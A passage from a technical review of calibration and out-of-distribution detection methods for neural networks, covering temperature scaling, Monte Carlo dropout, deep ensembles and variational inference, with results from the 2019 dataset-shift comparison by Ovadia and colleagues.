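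Papers that summarize OOD detection in one number usually report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The experimenter flags every input whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and the ROC curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of familiar inputs flagged, across all thresholds. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three familiar images have confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and two OOD images have confidences of 0.90 and 0.60. The OOD image has the lower confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

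AUROC depends only on how the inputs are ranked, so it doesn't measure calibration. A classifier with a confidence of 0.99 on every familiar image and 0.98 on every OOD image has a perfect AUROC, even though someone who took its probabilities at face value would trust it on all of them. AUROC can also penalize justified uncertainty. A familiar scan with an ambiguous shadow should get a probability near 50%, but if an OOD image gets 70%, that pair lowers the score. This happens because confidence and entropy combine aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to suspect that an input is unfamiliar.

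## 2015 to 2018: dropout, temperature scaling and deep ensembles

Four papers from 2015 to 2017 described methods that Ovadia and colleagues compared under dataset shift in 2019. The simplest method uses a network's confidence unchanged, and temperature scaling corrects that confidence with one number. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles average many predictions.

### Confidence as a warning sign

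Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested a method that needs no retraining or extra data. It runs an input through an ordinary trained classifier, takes the largest softmax probability, and flags the input if that probability is below a threshold.

The number can be badly misleading if read as a probability. When they gave a classifier of handwritten digits images of random noise, its average confidence was 91%. They blame the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities, so nearly uniform distributions are rare. But the classifier was usually even more confident about real digits, so its confidence could still help distinguish them from noise. The AUROC was 0.90 for telling digits from this noise, 0.95 for telling CIFAR-10 images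 from photographs of unrelated scenes, and 0.85 for telling digits from the letters of NotMNIST.

Their hardest case used a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. They trained it on newspaper text and tried to detect weblog text, which is fairly similar. The AUROC was 0.61, not much better than guessing.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also added background noise to speech recordings and called the results "out-of-distribution", although these were shifted inputs. One speech recognizer made more than twice as many errors on the noisy recordings, and its confidence separated them almost perfectly from the clean ones. A second network's error rate rose only from 29.7% to 30.4%, and its confidence separated noisy from clean recordings less well, with an AUROC as low as 0.68 for one type of noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel regard this as a weakness, and trained an additional module that detected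 the noise much better. For calibration, however, the second network's behaviour is about right, because a network that is nearly as accurate on noisy speech should be nearly as confident.

According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), this paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and its baseline was still hard to beat five years later.

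### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues tackled the size of the probabilities in 2017. Their method divides every logit by one positive number, the temperature *T*, before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + e^{z_2/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

In the earlier X-ray example, *T* = 2 turns logits of 4 and 0 back into 2 and 0, which lowers the confidence from 0.98 to 0.88. As *T* grows, each probability approaches 1/*K*. As *T* shrinks towards zero, the top answer's probability approaches 1.

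To find *T*, the engineer keeps the trained network fixed and picks the value that gives the lowest NLL on labelled data the network has not trained on. For CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for this. The search takes a fraction of a second. At the best temperature, the average logit of the correct answer equals the average logit expected under the network's own probabilities. In an overconfident network, the expected value starts out too high, and raising *T* lowers it.

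For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% and NLL from 1.498 to 1.044. The error rate stayed at 27.83%, since dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which class ranks highest.

More flexible corrections did no better, and some did much worse. Matrix scaling, which fits about 10,000 numbers for 100 categories, overfitted the 5,000 images and raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.49%. Vector scaling fits a separate multiplier for each category, and the multipliers were nearly equal. Guo and colleagues conclude that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional". A single temperature works when a network is overconfident to much the same degree throughout the test data, but a dataset shift could easily make the degree of overconfidence vary.

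They also looked for the cause of the overconfidence. ECE rose when they made networks deeper or wider, added batch normalization (a technique that standardizes values inside the network), or weakened the penalty on large parameters. In one training run on CIFAR-100, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while NLL on the same images got worse. They did not claim to have shown causation. The link with size did not hold for all the newer classifiers that Minderer and colleagues tested in 2021.

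Temperature scaling also adds no information about individual inputs. With two categories, it cannot change which of two scans has the higher confidence, so it cannot make an unfamiliar scan easier to detect. With more categories the order can change, but it still depends only on the logits the network already produced. Researchers are still studying the method's mathematical properties, for example in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026).

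### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step, the computer switches off a random selection of units, the small calculators that make up a network, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. After training, engineers normally switch all the units back on. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, suggested leaving the random switching on. They run the same input through the network *S* times, with different units off each time, and average the results:

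$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, W_s)$$

where *W<sub>s</sub>* stands for the parameters that remain active in pass *s*.

Suppose the logit for pneumonia is 4 higher than the other logit in half of the passes and 2 lower in the rest. The predicted probabilities of pneumonia are then 0.98 and 0.12, which average 0.55. Averaging the logit differences instead gives 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. The averaged probability is closer to 0.5 because it accounts for how much the prediction varies between passes.

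Gal and Ghahramani give this a Bayesian interpretation. A fully Bayesian network would weight every possible setting of its parameters by how plausible it is given the data. The resulting distribution, called the posterior, is too complicated to compute. Gal and Ghahramani show that training with dropout minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a simple distribution, which sets parts of the network to zero at random, and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. A deep Gaussian process is a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. Each pass through the network then amounts to one draw from an approximate posterior.

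The method is practical because anyone with a network trained with dropout can use it without changing the network. Gal and Ghahramani found that ten passes could be enough for a reasonable estimate. On each of ten regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, their method had a better NLL than two specialized Bayesian methods.

They also trained networks on measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and tested them far outside the period covered. Ordinary dropout gave a wrong value with high confidence, while the Monte Carlo version of the same network gave wide error bars. The width of these error bars depended on the network's activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input. Uncertainty kept growing with distance from the data when the network used ReLU, but levelled off when it used tanh, another common choice. Anyone using dropout to detect unfamiliar inputs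 would therefore have to choose the activation function carefully.

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) doubted the Bayesian interpretation of dropout. They argued that any sensible approximation of the posterior has to depend on the training data, but people often choose the dropout rate without using the data. They found it more natural to view dropout as an ensemble of networks that share parameters, which led them to try ensembles of networks with no shared parameters.

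### The deep ensemble recipe

Their method, which they first posted in December 2016, has four steps.

1. Train with a proper scoring rule. For most classifiers, which already minimize NLL, this changes nothing.
2. Optionally, add adversarial examples to the training data.
3. Start *M* networks from different random parameters and train each one separately on all the data, in a random order. The recommended default is *M* = 5.
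4. For each new input, average the members' predicted probabilities with equal weights.

An adversarial example is a copy of a training input with a small change chosen to increase the network's loss, the quantity that training minimizes. If ℓ is the loss, the copy is

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \ell(x, y)\bigr)$$

so every pixel moves by the same small amount *ε*, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues set *ε* to 1% of the range of the input, or 2.55 for pixel values from 0 to 255. Training on the copy with the original label discourages abrupt changes in the predictions near known examples. It helped on handwritten digits for every size of ensemble, but on house numbers it helped only slightly with one network and less as they added members. On regression it made no significant difference.

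For regression, each member predicts a mean *μ<sub>m</sub>* and a variance *σ<sub>m</sub>*², and training minimizes the NLL of a bell curve with that mean and variance. The ensemble's prediction is an equal mixture of *M* bell curves. To simplify it, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with one bell curve that has the same mean and variance:

$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\right) - \mu_*^2$$

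The variance is easier to interpret after some rearranging:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m - \mu_*)^2$$

The average of the members' variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the data. The spread of their means reflects epistemic uncertainty. If two members predict 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble predicts 12 with a variance of 1 + 4 = 5.

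A common shortcut was to train networks to predict only a mean and to use the spread of their predictions as the only measure of uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this with five networks on their largest regression dataset. Intervals that should have contained 80% of the true values contained about 20%, because the spread leaves out the noise in the data.

### Why resampling the training data hurt

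Earlier ensembles, such as those built from decision trees, often got their variety from bagging. Each member trains on *N* examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the original *N*. The chance that a particular example appears at least once is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{N} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.632$$

so each member never sees about 37% of the data. This can be worth it for models that would otherwise all turn out the same. Neural networks that start from different random parameters already turn out different, and they need a lot of data.

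Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, compared the accuracy of bagged networks with that of networks given different random starts. On CIFAR-10, a single network was right 77.1% of the time, four bagged networks 78.4%, and four networks with different random starts 80.7%. On ImageNet, five bagged networks of one design reached 55.0%, below the 58.9% of a single network trained on all the data, while random starts reached 64.1%. The bagged networks had all started from the same parameters, but they reached only 60.5% when given different starts as well. To test whether duplicated examples caused the loss, Lee and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on 31,500 distinct images, about 63% of the total. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount, suggesting that missing data was the main problem.

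Missing data is probably only part of the explanation. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for the number of distinct examples and still found no benefit from resampling over simpler methods. Bagged ensembles also did worse in every experiment in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024). In *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022), plain resampling gave larger errors than a standard deep ensemble on all eight datasets.

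Resampling can help, however, when the score covers joint predictions, the probabilities of several answers at once. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) reports that resampling helped larger ensembles on such a score, in an experiment on CIFAR-10 images with 1% of the labels scrambled. Most work on calibration scores each prediction separately, so this result has little bearing on that work.

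### What averaging guarantees

For NLL and the Brier score, an ensemble can never do worse than its members do on average. The proof uses Jensen's inequality. If a function *f* is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, then its value at an average is at most the average of its values:

$$f\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m\right) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f(a_m)$$

Minus the logarithm is convex. If *p<sub>m</sub>* is the probability that member *m* gives to the correct answer, then

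$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(-\log p_m\right)$$

The left side is the ensemble's NLL on one input, and the right side is the average of its members' NLLs on that input. Since the inequality holds for every input, it holds for the whole test set.

Squaring is convex too, which settles the matter for the Brier score. Here the gain even has an exact size. Write *p<sub>mk</sub>* for the probability that member *m* gives to category *k*, *p̄<sub>k</sub>* for the ensemble's average, and *y<sub>k</sub>* for the outcome. Expanding the squares gives

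$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k}(p_{mk}-y_k)^2 - \sum_{k}(\bar p_k - y_k)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k}(p_{mk}-\bar p_k)^2$$

The right side is the diversity of the members' predictions. It does not depend on the correct answer, so an engineer can calculate how much averaging improves the Brier score without labels. The guarantee also holds under any dataset shift, because the proof makes no assumptions about where the inputs come from. However, if the members all make the same mistake, the gain is zero.

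The guarantee is relative to the average member, so the best member may still beat the ensemble. It also does not cover accuracy. If there are two classes and three members give the correct one probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10, two members are right, but the average is 0.37, so the ensemble is wrong.

It also doesn't cover ECE, as the two perfectly calibrated classifiers from the earlier pneumonia example show. One predicts 90% for half of the scans and 30% for the other half, while the other predicts 60% for every scan. Averaging them gives 75% and 45% for the two halves, although the true frequencies are 90% and 30%.

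| | NLL | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 30%, by scan | 0.468 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Always 60% | 0.673 | 0.480 | 0 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.570 | 0.390 | 0 |
| Ensemble of the two | 0.528 | 0.345 | 0.150 |

The ensemble scores better than its members do on average on both proper scores, but worse than the better member. Its ECE rises from 0 to 0.15 because it is underconfident. By Jensen's inequality again, an ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members. This helps if the members are overconfident, as the networks of 2017 usually were, but harms calibration if they are already calibrated.

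### How much the first deep ensembles gained

Jensen's inequality doesn't determine the size of the gain. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured it on ImageNet with up to ten copies of Inception, an image classifier.

| Networks | Top-1 error | NLL | Brier score (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.275 |

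Top-1 error is the share of images for which the top answer is wrong. Adding the second network gave more than half of the total improvement in NLL, and adding the last five gave about an eighth, so the default of five looks sensible. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling lowered the NLL of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 0.896 to 0.866. The comparison with ensembles is only rough because the networks differ, and neither paper tested the two methods side by side.

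Lakshminarayanan and colleagues took the better NLL and Brier scores as a sign of good calibration, but some of the improvement must come from better accuracy. They did not report ECE.

On the smaller datasets of handwritten digits and house numbers, ensembles of *M* networks did better than *M* passes of Monte Carlo dropout on all three measures. They also needed far more training and storage, because each member is a separate network, while all the dropout passes use the same one.

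In regression, the ensemble had a better NLL than dropout on eight of ten datasets and was nearly level on the other two. But its root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical distance between the predicted mean and the true value, was often larger. The table shows four of the datasets where the ensemble's RMSE was larger, along with the NLL that Gal and Ghahramani later obtained by training dropout networks ten times longer.

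| Dataset | RMSE, dropout | RMSE, ensemble | NLL, dropout | NLL, dropout trained longer | NLL, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 5.23 | 6.03 | 3.04 | 2.94 | 3.06 |
| Energy efficiency | 1.66 | 2.09 | 1.99 | 1.72 | 1.38 |
| Protein structure | 4.36 | 4.71 | 2.89 | 2.87 | 2.83 |
| Yacht resistance | 1.11 | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.38 | 1.18 |

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues believe RMSE suffered because their networks minimized NLL rather than squared error. Their supplementary results only partly support this. Five networks trained on squared error had a lower RMSE on the energy data (1.61) but a much higher one on the yacht data (2.78).

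Training the dropout networks for longer narrows the gap in NLL. The ensemble is then better on five of the nine datasets for which both numbers exist, worse on three and level on one. This comparison favors dropout, because its networks trained for 4,000 passes through the data while each ensemble member trained for 40. Gal and Ghahramani corrected their error margins in October 2016 because they had been 4.5 times too large, but the ensembles paper gives the old ones. With the correct margins, dropout's lower RMSE on the concrete data looks much less like chance.

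### Early tests on unfamiliar inputs

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested networks on unfamiliar inputs. They showed the letters of NotMNIST to networks trained on handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles to networks trained on the house numbers of SVHN. These are OOD inputs in the narrow sense, though the paper describes the experiment as a test of robustness to "dataset shift".

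They plotted the entropy of the predictions, which was low for both methods on familiar digits. On letters, the ensemble's entropy rose quickly as they added members, while dropout still gave some letters an entropy close to zero. The ensemble's members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. The house-number networks showed the same contrast between the two methods. When they mixed digits and letters in one test set and kept only the most confident predictions, dropout's accuracy was still low because confident mistakes about letters remained, while the ensemble's was much higher.

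In a third test, they trained networks on ImageNet's dog categories and tested them on photographs from its other categories. This is harder than telling letters from digits because all the pictures come from the same collection. Uncertainty about the unknown categories increased with ensemble size. They did not run dropout on ImageNet, so this test does not show whether ensembles or dropout work better.

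These tests used only familiar images and completely unfamiliar ones, so they could not show whether confidence falls as much as accuracy when images gradually degrade.

The other early papers leave the same gap. Guo and colleagues tested no shifts, and Hendrycks and Gimpel mixed their speech with noise at a single volume. Gal and Ghahramani came closest by gradually rotating a handwritten 1 over 12 images. The network classified the first five images as a 1, the next two as a 5 and the last five as a 7, and the random passes disagreed widely around the middle of the sequence. But they rotated only one digit, which is not enough to measure calibration at any angle.

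## 2019: the first large comparison under dataset shift

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues measured how well the probabilities from seven methods remained reliable under dataset shift. They corrupted photographs in 80 ways, scrambled advertising data and rotated the whole MNIST test set by growing angles, extending a test that Gal and Ghahramani had run on a single digit. They presented the work at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and knew of no earlier large-scale comparison of this kind.

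The 2019 comparison tested how trustworthy each method's probabilities are under dataset shift, and whether good calibration on in-distribution data carries over to shifted data. It also tested whether any method's confidence falls along with its accuracy on many kinds of data.

### The seven methods

Four of the methods were a single network's own confidence, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. Each ensemble combined ten ordinary networks, twice the recommended default, trained without adversarial examples. Ovadia and colleagues added variational inference, which learns a probability distribution over a network's parameters, and versions of dropout and variational inference that need less computation because they apply only to the last layer.

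They left out methods that also model the inputs and methods with a separate OOD detector. Some detectors need sample OOD inputs in advance, which would make them hard to compare fairly with methods that see only the training data. For every dataset except ImageNet, an automatic search chose each method's settings, such as the learning rate, to minimize NLL on held-out in-distribution data.

### Variational inference over weights

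Weights are the parameters that multiply the signals passing through a network. In an ordinary network, each weight is one number. In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) instead give each weight a bell curve with a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*. Together, these bell curves form a distribution *q* over all the weights. Training adjusts each *μ* and *σ* to bring *q* as close as possible to the Bayesian posterior over weights given the training data *D*.

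Bayes' rule allows training to proceed without computing the posterior itself. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between *q* and the posterior is

$$\text{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,P(w \mid D)\bigr) = \text{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,P(w)\bigr) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log P(D \mid w)\bigr] + \log P(D)$$

where *P*(*w*) is the prior, a distribution over weights chosen before training. The last term does not depend on *q*, so training can ignore it and minimize the other two. The middle term is the NLL on the training data, averaged over weights drawn from *q*. It favors weights that fit the data and penalizes any spread that spoils the fit. The term before it penalizes *q* for moving away from the prior, which discourages very small spreads. A weight that hardly affects the predictions can therefore keep a wide bell curve, while one that matters a lot gets a narrow one.

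At each training step, the computer draws a random number *ε* for every weight from a standard bell curve and sets

$$w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$$

A weight with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 becomes 0.74 if *ε* is 1.2, and 0.3 if *ε* is −1. The computer runs the network with these weights and adjusts every *μ* and *σ* to reduce the two terms. To make a prediction, it draws the weights many times and averages the resulting probabilities. Blundell and colleagues describe this as training an infinite ensemble with only twice the parameters of one network.

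The method usually treats all the weights as independent, an assumption called the mean-field approximation. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, show what this does in a simple case. Suppose the data pin down the sum of two weights but say little about either one, so that the posterior gives each weight a standard deviation of 1 and the two a correlation of −0.9. If *q* kept both standard deviations at 1 but dropped the correlation, many of its draws would have the wrong sum and fit the data badly. The best independent bell curves have a standard deviation of only

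$$\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.44$$

so the approximation makes each weight look more than twice as certain as it is. Underestimating uncertainty is a common criticism of variational inference, as Riquelme and colleagues note.

Ovadia and colleagues could apply the method to every layer of their small MNIST network, but the ResNet for CIFAR-10 needed many changes. They used variational weights in only one layer of each block, removed batch normalization, changed the activation function, estimated the prior's standard deviations from the data and searched carefully for good starting values. Blundell and colleagues had found that adjusting the prior during training made their results worse, so there was no established procedure. The variational network for CIFAR-10 differed from the other networks in several ways, so variational inference alone can't explain its scores.

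### Uncertainty in the last layer only

The last-layer methods need much less computation. Almost all of a network's computation goes into turning the input into a list of features, which the last layer combines into logits. If only the last layer is random, the computer calculates the features once and repeats only the last layer's step.

The idea came from Riquelme and colleagues, who trained an ordinary network, discarded its last layer and fitted a Bayesian linear regression to its features. They tested it on contextual bandits, problems in which a program learns which actions bring high rewards by repeatedly choosing one and observing the result. On these problems the method was robust and easy to tune, while full variational inference did poorly because its uncertainty estimates were slow to settle.

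Linear regression has a simple formula for the exact posterior, including the correlations between weights, but softmax classifiers do not. Ovadia and colleagues instead used mean-field variational inference in the last layer, or dropout on the features entering it, so they did not directly test the regression method that had worked for bandits.

### Six tasks

All the tasks were classification, but the inputs ranged from photographs to DNA.

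| Training data | Network | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet | Rotated digits, digits moved sideways, letters |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 20-layer ResNet | 16 corruptions at 5 severities, house numbers |
| ImageNet photographs | 50-layer ResNet | 16 corruptions at 5 severities |
| Messages from 10 newsgroups | One-layer LSTM, which reads a text word by word | Messages from 10 other newsgroups, unrelated sentences |
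| Criteo advertising records | Three hidden layers | Records with scrambled categories |
| DNA from 10 classes of bacteria | Convolutional network | DNA from 60 other classes |

The Criteo task is to predict whether someone will click on an online advertisement. Each of its 37 million records has 13 numbers and 26 categories. To create a shift, Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some of the categories, raising the probability of replacement in steps. This roughly imitates a real problem for advertisers, whose categories appear and disappear over time.

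Only the digits, photographs and advertising records provide shifted inputs with known labels, so only they can test calibration under shift.

### Results on corrupted photographs

The paper's appendix gives the quartiles of each score across all corrupted versions of a test set. A single network's 75th-percentile ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.288, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 29 percentage points or more on a quarter of the corrupted sets.

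| CIFAR-10, corrupted | ECE, 25th percentile | ECE, median | ECE, 75th percentile | NLL, median | Brier score, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 1.120 | 0.425 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.871 | 0.392 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.771 | 0.349 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | 0.823 | 0.363 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 1.086 | 0.416 |
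| Last-layer variational | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 1.158 | 0.431 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.653 | 0.299 |

| ImageNet, corrupted | ECE, 25th percentile | ECE, median | ECE, 75th percentile | NLL, median | Brier score, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 2.912 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 2.837 | 0.726 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 3.046 | 0.754 |
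| Last-layer dropout | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 2.858 | 0.723 |
| Last-layer variational | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 3.504 | 0.766 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 2.446 | 0.667 |

Ovadia and colleagues define the Brier score with a division by the number of categories, but the values in their tables cannot include it. With that division, no score could exceed 0.2 on CIFAR-10 or 0.002 on ImageNet, yet the tables contain values up to 0.747 and 0.938 respectively. The quartile labels in the NLL rows for CIFAR-10 are also swapped, since the row labelled as the 25th percentile holds the highest values and the row labelled as the 75th holds the lowest. The medians are unaffected.

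The ensemble had the best median NLL and Brier score on both datasets and was the most accurate method under shift. Its advantage in calibration depended on how severe the shift was. At the 25th percentile of ECE, dropout and temperature scaling did slightly better than the ensemble on CIFAR-10, possibly because averaging had made the ensemble underconfident on mildly corrupted images. At the median, dropout and the ensemble had almost the same ECE. At the 75th percentile, the ensemble's ECE was well below every other method's, and on ImageNet it was less than half of dropout's. But the ensemble's ECE on CIFAR-10 still rose from 0.031 at the 25th percentile to 0.110 at the 75th, so its confidence, like that of the other methods, did not fall as much as its accuracy.

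On at least a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, the single network had a worse NLL than blind guessing. Giving each of the ten categories a probability of 10% produces an NLL of log 10, or 2.303. With the labels corrected, the single network's 75th-percentile NLL was 2.356, and the ensemble's was 1.543.

On ImageNet, dropout had a lower ECE than the single network, meaning that its probabilities matched its accuracy better. But those probabilities were less informative, and its median NLL and Brier score were both worse. The appendix nevertheless says that ensembles and dropout outperformed all other methods. Dropout may be able to do better than this, because Ovadia and colleagues had not tuned the methods on ImageNet, and it may need a larger network to make up for the units it switches off.

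Temperature scaling, by contrast, did better on corrupted photographs than its reputation suggests. It improved the single network's ECE at every quartile and cut the median on CIFAR-10 by more than half, although Jasper Snoek and Zachary Nado, two of the study's authors, wrote in a January 2020 blog post that it "often made things worse on shifted data". The benefit shrank as the shift grew, and at the 75th percentile on CIFAR-10 the ECE was still 0.180. This fits how the method works, since it corrects overconfidence by a fixed amount while the overconfidence keeps growing.

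The last-layer methods gave almost no improvement on CIFAR-10. Both had a slightly worse median ECE than the single network, and both did worse than it on house numbers. A plausible reason is that an unfamiliar image passes through all the ordinary layers before it reaches the random one. If those layers turn it into features that resemble a truck's, every version of the last layer will classify it as a truck. On ImageNet, however, last-layer dropout was about as good as temperature scaling.

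On the house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of any method, but if it softens the probabilities, it raises the entropy of familiar images too. The ensemble also had high entropy on the house numbers and was more accurate on the photographs.

### Whether the ensemble won by being larger

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many parameters as one network, and a reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) asked whether this was the reason for its success. In the published paper, Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters (the small pattern detectors in each layer) in their CIFAR-10 networks, with and without dropout. At medium and high shift, the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals.

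Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the parameters, because each layer then has twice as many filters and each filter has twice as many inputs. The wide network was still less than half the size of the ten-member ensemble. A five-member ensemble is a closer match in size, and Ovadia and colleagues found that five members gave most of the benefit, although the scores on CIFAR-10 kept improving slightly up to 50. Under heavy shift, five separate networks did much better than a single network, while making that network about four times as large didn't help.

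This makes size alone an unlikely explanation for these networks. But Ovadia and colleagues tried only one increase in size, on one small design and one dataset. From 2021 onwards, researchers tested the explanation on much larger networks.

They also varied the number of random draws for the other methods. Dropout and variational inference improved with more draws, but gained little after about five. The last-layer methods hardly improved, which suggests that their draws were too similar for averaging to help.

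### Variational inference on digits, and since

The ensemble was not the best method on MNIST. Rotating or translating the digits made every method less accurate, and the methods differed little in accuracy. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but by far the best Brier score on heavily shifted ones. It was the least confident method overall, and its few high-confidence predictions were correct more often than those of the other methods. When shown letters instead of digits, most of the other methods were still very confident.

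Variational inference's win on MNIST is surprising because critics accuse the method of underestimating uncertainty. NeurIPS reviewers asked why it did so well there and so poorly elsewhere, and the published paper does not explain it. One reviewer noted that the method was no more accurate under shift than its rivals, so the gain must have come from lower confidence. It was still competitive on CIFAR-10, where its Brier score at the 75th percentile was second to the ensemble's. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that the method was promising on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but hard to get working on larger datasets, and they report no full variational results for ImageNet.

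That difficulty has since eased. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, introduced IVON, a training algorithm that needs about as much computation as Adam, a standard algorithm for training ordinary networks. IVON estimates how sharply the loss curves as each weight changes, and gives weights with sharper curvature narrower bell curves. With IVON, a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet reached an accuracy of 77.5% and an ECE of 0.022, compared with 76.6% and 0.038 using SGD, the standard algorithm for such networks.

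They also compared it with ensembles, using a 20-layer ResNet on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

| CIFAR-10, uncorrupted | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, SGD | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Single network, method of Blundell and colleagues | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| Single network, IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Ensemble of 5, SGD | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| Ensemble of 5, IVON | 94.4% | 0.179 | 0.029 |

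A single variational network is now better calibrated than an ordinary ensemble on this dataset, though it is still less accurate and has a worse NLL. An ensemble of IVON networks has the best accuracy and NLL, but its ECE is probably higher than that of any member alone, as expected when averaging lowers the confidence of well-calibrated networks. These results are in-distribution, so they do not contradict the ensemble's lead on heavily corrupted images. On house numbers, IVON's AUROC was 0.892, against 0.867 for the ordinary network, but Shen and colleagues did not include ensembles in that comparison.

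### Scrambled advertising data

The ad-click results are the clearest exception to the ensemble's success in calibration.

| Criteo, scrambled | ECE, median | NLL, median | Brier score, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.097 | 0.788 | 0.385 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.113 | 0.829 | 0.391 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.085 | 0.577 | 0.373 |
| Variational inference | 0.254 | 7.479 | 0.512 |
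| Last-layer dropout | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.379 |
| Last-layer variational | 0.127 | 0.633 | 0.396 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.100 | 0.552 | 0.366 |

The ensemble's median ECE was no better than the single network's, but its NLL was much lower. NLL rises sharply when the correct answer gets a very low probability, and averaging the members' predictions helps prevent this. If one member of ten gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4, the ensemble gives it at least 0.04, even if the other nine give it almost none. The NLL for that prediction is at most 3.2, compared with 13.8 for a single network that gives the correct answer a probability of one in a million. ECE compares average confidence with accuracy within each group of predictions, so a few such extreme errors barely affect it.

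The ensemble had the best AUC and Brier score at most levels of scrambling, but dropout overtook it on the Brier score once more than 60% of the categories were random. Ovadia and colleagues split the Brier score into its components and found that worsening reliability caused most of the decline. The ensemble's resolution, its ability to separate likely clicks from unlikely ones, fell faster than that of any other method.

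About a quarter of the ads in the dataset received a click, so a forecaster who ignored the ad and always predicted 25% would have a Brier score of 0.375, an NLL of 0.562 and perfect calibration. At the median level of scrambling, the ensemble was only slightly better than this forecaster, and the single network was worse. At the 75th percentile, every method had a worse Brier score than the forecaster. The ensemble degraded less than the other methods, but a company whose data had changed this much would do about as well by always predicting the average click rate.

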